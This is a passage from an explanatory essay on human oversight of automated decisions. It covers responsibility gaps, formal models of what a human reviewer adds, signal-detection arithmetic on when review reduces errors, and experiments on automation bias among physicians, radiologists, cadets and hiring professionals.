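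Kozlovski illustrates tracking with a self-driving car. A car that hurries to get its passenger home for a football match, but takes the corners safely and obeys the law, meets the tracking condition. A car that copies the passenger's habit of ignoring a certain stop sign does not, because it responds to his preferences but not to other people's safety. Cigna's process also fails the condition, because a patient's medical need for a test was a relevant reason to pay for it, but nobody opened the file where that reason might have appeared.

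A test driver could satisfy the tracing condition if her employer trained her properly for the task, the car gave her a workable way to take over, and she understood that she was responsible. Just naming someone is not enough, and Kozlovski argues that arbitrarily declaring the safety driver or a software engineer responsible for the fatal Uber crash of 2018 would not have met the condition.

Tracing requires only that there be at least one suitable person, who need not be the overseer. An engineer who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it could satisfy the condition while newspapers blame an overseer who signs blindly. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control and still contain a moral crumple zone. Whether the public blames people in line with the two conditions is an experimental question.

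The standard is also partly vague. Its proponents leave open how well the responsible person must understand the system, so that designers can adapt the standard to different settings. Kozlovski objects that reasons sometimes do not determine a best choice, as when someone is equally suited to being a lawyer or a clarinettist. In such cases there may be no single output for a system to track. An overseer who approves one of several defensible outputs has not made an error just because a critic would have preferred another.

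### Doubts about the gap

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap to fill. According to Danaher's (2022) summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard holds that if we can trace the harm to a human, that person is responsible. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit. Peter Königs, and Sebastian Köhler and colleagues, have also raised doubts about the gap. According to Da Silva, Köhler's group holds that a gap exists only if it seems fitting to hold someone to account and the people available are less accountable than the case seems to call for.

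Ordinary ideas of negligence and recklessness remove many apparent gaps in responsibility. A company that knows its system makes serious errors and uses it without safeguards is reckless, and one that never tests its system is negligent. Neither charge requires anyone to have predicted the particular error. Even Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers are responsible. In the Cigna case, the obvious candidates for blame are the people who decided that doctors would sign denials without seeing the files.

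Some cases will remain in which everyone took reasonable care. A sceptic will call these accidents, as Matthias himself does in one example. A technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. It matters little to an overseer whether philosophers call such a case an accident or a responsibility gap, because blaming her would be unfair either way.

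Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, but there cannot be a reason to do the impossible. Their argument works against gaps as they define them, but Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories allow and the amount that strong intuitions call for. Such a mismatch involves no contradiction, although the intuitions may be wrong.

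Their positive proposal is more useful. They say the real problem is a control gap, which exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate if it is a machine. The duty to close the gap belongs largely to "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers, managers and regulators. In one example, the safety officers and managers of an industrial plant fail to introduce crucial safety measures, and a machine injures a worker. The operators are involved in the accident but have an excuse, and the enablers are indirectly to blame.

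A control gap can exist before anything has gone wrong. With nominal control, for example, a company that sets up a review nobody can perform has done something wrong even if every output so far happens to be right. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly attributes any accountability gap in military AI to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a careful institution can also end up with a gap through bad luck.

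Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks some are welcome. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which competing obligations cannot all be met and any decision leaves a moral stain. Doctors faced such choices when they allocated scarce ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He argues that delegating some of these decisions to machines could spare people part of the burden, but only if society accepts that nobody will be responsible in the usual way. This implies that adding a nominal overseer could defeat the purpose, since she would carry the burden of a choice she did not make.

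### Does taking the job make the overseer responsible?

An employer might say that the overseer knew what she was signing up for. Champagne and Tonkens develop this idea into a proposal they call "blank check" responsibility. Before an army deploys autonomous weapons, a president or general would agree to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do, in exchange for the prestige of the office. They compare this to a ship's captain, who answers for her officers' conduct even without a clear causal link to it. They admit that this resembles scapegoating but argue that informed and unforced consent makes it fair. Someone forced into the agreement is not liable, but whoever forced them arguably is.

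Few overseers meet these conditions. A general who doubts the weapons can decline to deploy them, but a claims reviewer or a safety driver usually has no say in whether the system runs, and gets little prestige in return for the risk. The reviewer may also have learned only after starting the job how little time she would have for each case.

A more basic problem, even in the general's case, is that agreeing to take the blame does not make a person culpable. People can agree to pay for damage they did not cause, as insurers do, but blame implies that they did something wrong, and an agreement cannot make that true. Whether the general is culpable therefore depends on whether she took every reasonable precaution, regardless of what she signed.

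Accepting a role can more plausibly create a duty to answer for what happened. An overseer can say how much time she had, what she saw and whether she reported any problems. She may be unable to say why the system produced its output, and Kozlovski describes Herbert as "a messenger delivering the system's verdict". An inquiry can still fairly ask for her account without presuming she is at fault, and her answers may well lead it to the people who designed her job.

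An overseer may also have had a duty to refuse the role. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks draw on the philosopher Robert Goodin's idea that people with an obligation should make sure they are in a position to fulfil it. They are mainly interested in enablers, but the idea also applies to overseers. Someone who undertakes to check a system's outputs should find out whether she can, and should object or decline if she cannot. If she signs anyway, she may be indirectly to blame, much like a driver who gets into the car drunk. Her fault is vouching for a check that did not happen, which is usually a smaller wrong than causing the harm herself.

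This duty varies in strength. A doctor with a professional licence and other job prospects can refuse more easily than a temporary worker who needs the wages. If an employer replaces a reviewer who refuses with a more compliant one, her refusal protects nobody, though it keeps her from giving a false assurance. The role may also become impossible gradually. If an operator's skills fade through years of monitoring, as Bainbridge described, there may be no particular day when she should have noticed and resigned.

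### Who would say that the overseer has been wronged

Matthias calls it an injustice to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control, and Sparrow says the same of holding the commanding officer responsible. Both would therefore consider it unjust to blame an overseer who lacked control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would usually agree, because they think she has an excuse and the fault lies with the enablers. Tigard's reasoning also protects her, since Tigard rejects the search for a culprit when no one is a fitting target of blame. Champagne and Tonkens would disagree if she had freely accepted the risk with full knowledge, but not if she had to accept it to keep her job.

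None of these positions excuses an overseer who had the file, the time and the authority but did not look. Many real overseers have enough control to catch a few errors but not most of them. Such a person can owe an apology for her own carelessness and still have a legitimate complaint if a court or an employer holds her responsible for the whole harm. On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account, those who created the role may have failed in their duty even if nobody blames her.

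## Formal models of what a human overseer adds

Calling an overseer's control nominal is a claim about what she could have changed. Computability theory, which studies what problems machines can solve, can describe the points at which a person's answer could alter a result. Signal detection theory describes how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones, and researchers can use it to calculate whether her review reduces or increases errors.

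### Where a person can enter a computation

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models the overseer as an oracle, which in computability theory is an outside source that a program can consult. The program runs until it reaches a certain step, queries the oracle, and continues with the answer. A human overseer may be tired, biased or wrong, but she still counts as an oracle because the system's developer cannot write down in advance how she will answer.

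A problem "reduces" to an oracle if a program with access to that oracle can solve it. In a many-one reduction, the program queries the oracle once and must output its answer unchanged. In a Turing reduction, the program can make any number of queries and continue computing after each answer. For example, if an oracle can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, a machine can find out whether a program runs forever by querying the oracle and reversing its answer. This is a Turing reduction. No many-one reduction can solve the same problem, because it can't reverse the oracle's answer.

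Some questions make no difference. Chiodo and colleagues call a query real only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. A route planner that asks for the driver's favourite colour and then shows the same route regardless has made no real query. The option to stop the machine without any output does not count either. They use a route planner to illustrate three set-ups:

| Set-up | Formal description | Route planner |
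|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | No real queries. The machine computes a total function, a rule that fixes an output for every input, and the person can only stop it | Shows one route, which the driver takes or ignores |
| Endpoint action | One real query, and the answer is the output (many-one reduction) | Shows several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | Several real queries, possibly with no limit set in advance (Turing reduction) | Asks when the driver is leaving, who is coming and what they need to bring, and may end by suggesting the train |

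A person who must approve every output but cannot change any is in the loop in the usual sense, though Chiodo and colleagues count her as only a trivial monitor. They favour involved interaction, because a machine that can consult the same person more often can solve more problems, and she has more chances to notice that something is wrong.

The formalism does not account for human limits. A planner could replace twenty yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of about a million routes. The two are almost equivalent mathematically, but no driver could use the list.

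The classification by Chiodo and colleagues can also miss nominal control. The German company SCHUFA sold credit scores to banks, which relied on them so heavily that the EU's top court treated the scoring itself as an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues say the banks had moved from endpoint action to trivial monitoring. But by their own definition, a query is real if different answers could change the output, however the person actually answers. The banks could have departed from the score, so the query to them was still real. The classification therefore gives an upper limit on a person's influence. A doctor's 1.2-second sign-off could still count as an endpoint action if withholding it meant that the insurer paid.

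### Ways to fail

Chiodo and colleagues also sort the failures of human oversight into five categories. One of their examples is the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral, when more than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade.

| Where the failure lies | Examples | At Notre-Dame |
|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Unexpected inputs, biased or wrong outputs | None reported, since the system detected the fire |
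| Process and workflow | Too little time or power, unrealistic expectations | An employee on his third day worked unsupervised, and checking the attic meant a six-minute climb |
| Human–machine interface | Incomplete outputs, poor training | The alarm gave no exact location, and a guard went to the wrong building |
| The human | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | The employee phoned his manager instead of the fire brigade |
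| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws, external pressure | French fire alarms do not alert the brigade automatically |

The list grew out of one author's ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, where developers repeatedly dismissed such problems as human error and so not their responsibility. It is useful for finding weak points but does not show how common each failure is.

### Does explaining more mean blaming less clearly?

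Chiodo and colleagues describe an "unavoidable" trade-off between making a process easy to explain and being able to tell what caused a bad result. When the machine consults a person along the way, each real query exposes an intermediate step in a form people can read, which makes the process easier to explain. But the more the person's answers and the machine's calculations affect each other, the harder it becomes to tell which of them caused a bad result. When the person makes only a single decision at the end, their part is clear but the machine's reasoning stays hidden.

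They do not prove this, and their definitions measure neither explainability nor responsibility. A simple counterexample is a points system whose arithmetic fits on one page, with a clerk who accepts or changes the result. The system makes one real query, but anyone can follow its arithmetic and the clerk's role is clear. Conversely, a machine could prompt a person fifty times to choose between A and B without revealing anything about its reasons.

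Tracing a result through many exchanges is also more feasible than Chiodo and colleagues suggest. The machine in their formalism is deterministic, so an investigator with a full log could change one answer and run it again. They object that each answer changes the later questions and how the person thinks about them. The rerun may therefore reach a question that nobody ever put to the overseer. This makes attribution uncertain in some cases, but not impossible in all of them.

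Simple set-ups do not guarantee clear responsibility either. Chiodo and colleagues classify the fatal Uber crash of 2018 as a case of trivial monitoring, and they find failures in all five of their categories. Legal liability fell on the driver, who was easy to identify, but that did not settle who caused the death. The trade-off is therefore at most a tendency, and a moral crumple zone may form because responsibility in a simple set-up looks clear.

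Like the control-room operators whose alarm was always worth obeying, an overseer can have the final say and contribute almost nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure her causal share using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

share = H(final decision, given the system's output) / H(final decision)

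H stands for entropy. The operator's share is 0 if she always follows the system, because its output then leaves no uncertainty about her decision, and 1 if her decisions have nothing to do with the output. Douer and Meyer applied this to an imaginary weapon whose operator makes the final decision on every target, assuming that she is rational and has the same priorities as the designers. When the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, her share fell below 20%, and at three times as good it was close to zero. The share measures how much she influences decisions, not whether she improves them, so an operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 1.

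### When review removes errors

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes treating the question of whether an overseer improves results as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer looks for wrong outputs among right ones. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell them apart, and her response bias is how readily she reports an error on given evidence. An overseer who rejects every output catches every error but has no sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a single accuracy score cannot show whether an overseer has become more sensitive or just readier to report errors.

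Two rates describe a human overseer's performance: the hit rate h, the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and the false override rate f, the share of right outputs she changes. Suppose a system produces N outputs and a share e of them are wrong. Assume for now that all errors are equally serious and that an override replaces an output with its opposite, such as "deny" with "pay".

1. Before review there are eN errors.
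2. The overseer corrects a share h of them, which removes ehN errors.
3. She also changes a share f of the (1 − e)N right outputs, which adds (1 − e)fN errors.
4. Review therefore reduces the total only if **e·h > (1 − e)·f**.

In other words, more than half of her overrides have to be right.

A hypothetical reviewer who must check 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, it makes 8 errors. With a hit rate of 30%, she corrects 2.4 of them on average and leaves 5.6. With a false override rate of 1%, she also changes about 3.9 of the 392 right outputs to wrong ones. The total is about 9.5 errors, compared with 8 if nobody had reviewed the cases.

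The condition can also be written as h/f > (1 − e)/e. For this reviewer, h/f is 30, so the condition holds only if the system's error rate is above about 3.2%. The table shows what happens if h and f stay the same while the system improves.

| System error rate | h/f needed | Errors in 400 cases before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 40 | 31.6 |
| 5% | 19 | 20 | 17.8 |
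| 2% | 49 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 99 | 4 | 6.8 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

When a system has an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who catches every error improves accuracy only if they wrongly override fewer than one in 999 correct outputs. A very inaccurate system is easier to improve on. When a system is wrong as often as Michigan's MIDAS was without human involvement, even overriding its outputs at random improves accuracy.

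The reviewer in the example would do more good than harm if she overrode less often, but the gain would be small. The usual version of signal detection theory assumes that the evidence from right and wrong outputs follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for calculating it from the two rates. The reviewer's sensitivity is about 1.8. If missing an error is as bad as spoiling a right output, she should override only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. She would then catch about 10% of the errors and spoil about 0.1% of the right outputs, leaving a total of 7.6 errors instead of 8. She would need better information or more time to reduce errors much further.

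People do not always find the best threshold. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students sort rectangles into intact and defective items with the help of a classifier. Students who were poor at the task but had an accurate classifier reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone, so they would have done better to follow it every time. The task was artificial, but the result shows that a person with real influence can make a good system worse.

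The table probably overstates what the reviewer adds, because her hit rate may fall as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. Pay can make this worse. If she earns a fixed amount for each correct output, doubling her hit rate from 30% to 60% raises her income only one-twentieth as much when the system's error rate is 0.1% as when it is 2%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that pays only for observed accuracy, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the system's error rate approaches zero. The model assumes a rational worker who weighs only money against effort, so professional pride might slow the decline in effort.

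### Unequal costs and missing benefits

Some errors usually do more harm than others. If a missed error does harm M and a false override does harm F, review reduces the total harm from errors only if e·h·M > (1 − e)·f·F. The reviewer who turned 8 errors into 9.5 is therefore still worth having if a missed error does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a false override, as could easily be true of a missed tumour compared with an unnecessary scan. If a false override does more harm than a missed error, she needs a ratio even higher than 49.

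The reviewer's time also costs money. Under the rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), review is worthwhile only if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose the more cautious reviewer, who cuts 8 errors to 7.6, earns $30 an hour for an eight-hour day. Her employer pays $240 a day to remove 0.4 errors, or about $600 per error.

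The assumption that an override yields the right answer holds only when there are two possible answers. In one experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected a wrong AI suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. The hit rate in the inequality must therefore count only the errors that the overseer corrects, not all the errors they notice. Langer and colleagues add that, for unfair outputs, someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can tell which overrides were hits.

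The inequality also treats all cases alike. Suppose the system can pick out 40 doubtful cases that contain 6 of the 8 errors. The error rate among them is 15%, so the required ratio falls to about 5.7. Even at her old rates of 30% and 1%, the reviewer would cut total errors from 8 to about 6.5, and she would have 12 minutes per case instead of 72 seconds. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* similarly recommends AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses, so that people know where to look.

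Counting corrected cases misses some benefits of review. The prospect of review may deter a developer from releasing a careless system, or a claimant from lying to it. One error reported by the overseer may lead engineers to fix a fault that would have affected thousands of later cases. Review could also preserve human skills. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that making doctors reach their own diagnosis may help preserve their ability to do so, although this did not make them better overseers in its experiment.

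People may also value a human decision for its own sake, as a matter of dignity. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only shrank. An organisation could therefore gain legitimacy from a reviewer who adds more errors than she removes, a risk that Chen and colleagues call "human-washing".

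## Experiments on whether overseers catch a system's errors

Researchers test how many of a machine's errors people catch by giving them its advice, making some of it wrong on purpose, and seeing which errors they miss.

In an influential early experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse at monitoring than people who had to watch the instruments themselves. Those with the computer missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Skitka and colleagues argued that automated prompts make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort" to look for other evidence. *Black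 Box Warning* quotes this passage in a discussion of medical AI.

Twenty years later, the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied risk scores like those some US courts use. They asked online workers to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Workers who saw an algorithm's score still made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge how accurate the score was. Seeing the score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. Gaube and colleagues cite this work as evidence that human oversight can itself introduce errors and bias.

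### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Half the physicians received the chatbot's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The physicians given planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers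 Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the 14-point gap is hard to interpret. A physician who ignored the chatbot would also have done worse than one who followed good advice. Some of the gap may therefore come from lacking good advice rather than being misled.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of medical imaging, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so the benefit of correct feedback can be roughly separated from the harm of incorrect feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, so most of the difference came from the benefit of correct feedback. People may be harder to mislead once they have committed to an answer, though this did not help the doctors in the system-malfunction experiment described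 earlier.

### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. To simulate work and a loan, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted how well an applicant would perform. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" version did not.

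The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some professionals worked without AI, some with the fair AI and some with the generic AI. Each professional's pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

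The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and they discriminated against women when using the generic AI, which strongly favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce their bias based on nationality.

The overseers didn't follow either AI very closely, though. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The overseers did not single out the discriminatory recommendations for rejection, so their disagreements with the AI did not prevent discrimination. An auditor who looked only at how often they disagreed might have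 missed this and concluded that they were thinking for themselves.

The experiment also gave participants a reason to follow discriminatory recommendations. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had, and the generic models were more accurate by the researchers' measure (about 91% compared with 85%). Overseers who know a recommendation is unfair may still follow it if their pay depends on something other than fairness.

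### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from a few features, such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

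People with a moderate background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, relied on the AI most. They had an estimated 25% chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

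These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance rather than error. The participants also did barely better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five rounds when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who has just learned she is that bad at a task has good reason to listen to an adviser, particularly one described as thoroughly tested. Participants who got every practice round right did change their answers less often.

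A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the original study. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. They suggest that military training explains it, but acknowledge they can't prove this. The cadets also took the survey three years later and may have been more motivated.

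Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That number is doubtful because they count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so people who already had the right answer and kept it may count as having rejected the advice. The sample size suggests that this happened. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and about four-ninths of those came with AI advice, or about 1,560 rounds. The reported total is 1,592, so it seems to include the rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant.

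### Why people miss errors

Expertise offers some protection. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
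|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so it would have been hard to predict from their ordinary results how much they would differ when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

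*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern in a simulation with radiology residents. They made the correct decision about how to manage a patient 84.0% of the time when the AI's estimate of cancer risk was right and 67.3% of the time when it was wrong. Residents early in their training accounted for most of the drop. In the imaging study where participants answered first, wrong feedback lowered students' scores by 9.6 points, twice the overall drop, although right feedback helped them about as much as it helped everyone else. Inexperienced staff can also benefit most from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

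The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Requiring overseers to write a reason for rejecting a recommendation, when they can accept it with one click, could also reduce corrections.

Weak incentives may explain part of the older evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The four studies without automation bias all used experts doing work that resembled their own. This fits the idea that people check more carefully when they know the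 job and care about the result. But the radiologists and the Pakistani physicians were also experts doing familiar work, and they followed wrong advice.

These experiments show little about how well people catch rare errors, because in most of them the researchers planted many errors. The AI was wrong in half the cases for the treatment group in Pakistan and in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. An organisation would be unlikely to keep a system that erred so often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for medical AI, doctors may miss a larger share of an accurate system's errors than they did in these trials.

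These experiments do little to separate the effect of time pressure from other causes, and none compared a light caseload with a heavy one. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and better-hidden aircraft. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, so wrong advice can get past people who aren't especially rushed.

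### What helped

Explanations are a popular remedy, but their record is mixed. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer choices in a parole task, although fairer decisions can still contain as many mistakes.

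A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and raised their confidence, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but not in ways that would have exposed hidden defects, and they were about equally confident whether or not they found the defects.

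Telling people which cases to doubt has worked better. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating three other AI models gave the advice. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

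The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. If the light did, the physicians may have just trusted three other models instead of the first, without becoming more vigilant. That would help only as long as the other models don't make the same mistakes.

Another approach is to withhold the AI's advice when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from bad advice overall but led them to miss more cases of the condition they were looking for.

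### When people and machines do better together

Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only for combinations of a person and an AI that do better than either could alone, and treat it as the most demanding goal of oversight.

Many medical trials have not shown that physicians using AI outperform the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 US physicians access to a chatbot. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that AI helped physicians make better diagnoses, but did not show that they outperformed the AI alone.

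*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to synergy. The study used an AI that recommends how much fluid and how much of a blood-pressure drug to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations appeared better overall than the treatments doctors had given, but not in several kinds of complex case. After five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment, the researchers gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex cases each.

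Physicians working without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the AI's recommendation would have done so only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation and then decided for themselves did so 56.3% of the time. They clearly did better than the AI, but their lead over unaided physicians was not statistically significant.

Physicians did this by adjusting the advice. The possible treatments formed a grid, with fluids on one axis and the drug on the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who moved one step away from it were far more likely to find an optimal treatment than those who chose something more distant. Physicians also tended to move one step away more often when the advice was poor than when it was good. Automation bias remained, since seeing a recommendation made physicians more likely to choose it whether or not it was good.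 But a slightly wrong recommendation could be a useful starting point, and a few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

Less prescriptive advice did not protect physicians from errors, contrary to what Sivaraman and colleagues had expected. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose an optimal treatment 47.9% of the time. Those who saw only options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, which was significantly worse than the result with a single recommendation. Some physicians found it frustrating to get conflicting options and have to work out why the AI had suggested them.

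The sepsis physicians differed from Goh's in two ways that probably matter. They knew more than the AI about the cases in front of them, whereas Goh's physicians worked with a chatbot that outscored them. They could also change a recommendation by degrees, which an overseer who can only approve or reject cannot do. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone also suggests that relative skill matters. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but they tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own. This weakens the case for adding a human overseer to a system that outperforms people.

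### From the laboratory to the job

Most of these tasks were short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes and the sepsis physicians 18, too little time to test for the fading attention that Bainbridge described. Unlike a newcomer, an overseer who has watched a nearly faultless system for six months may have become complacent, or may have learned where the system tends to go wrong. Researchers have begun to design experiments that measure these effects of repeated use, as in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026).

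Participants also usually receive a recommendation and respond to it. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not detect errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Skitka and colleagues studied those errors in 1999, but the recent medical trials mostly show the doctor a suggestion, so the doctor knows there is something to check. Monitoring a system that gives no alert when it fails could be much harder.

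With real stakes, overseers might correct more errors or fewer. The physicians judged written cases, so their mistakes harmed no patients, and the cadets took part for bonus points worth 0.1% of their course. People might check more carefully if a mistake could kill someone. But an employee may have reasons not to correct an error she has noticed. When the Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of its professionals afterwards, they described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

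## Experiments on who gets blamed

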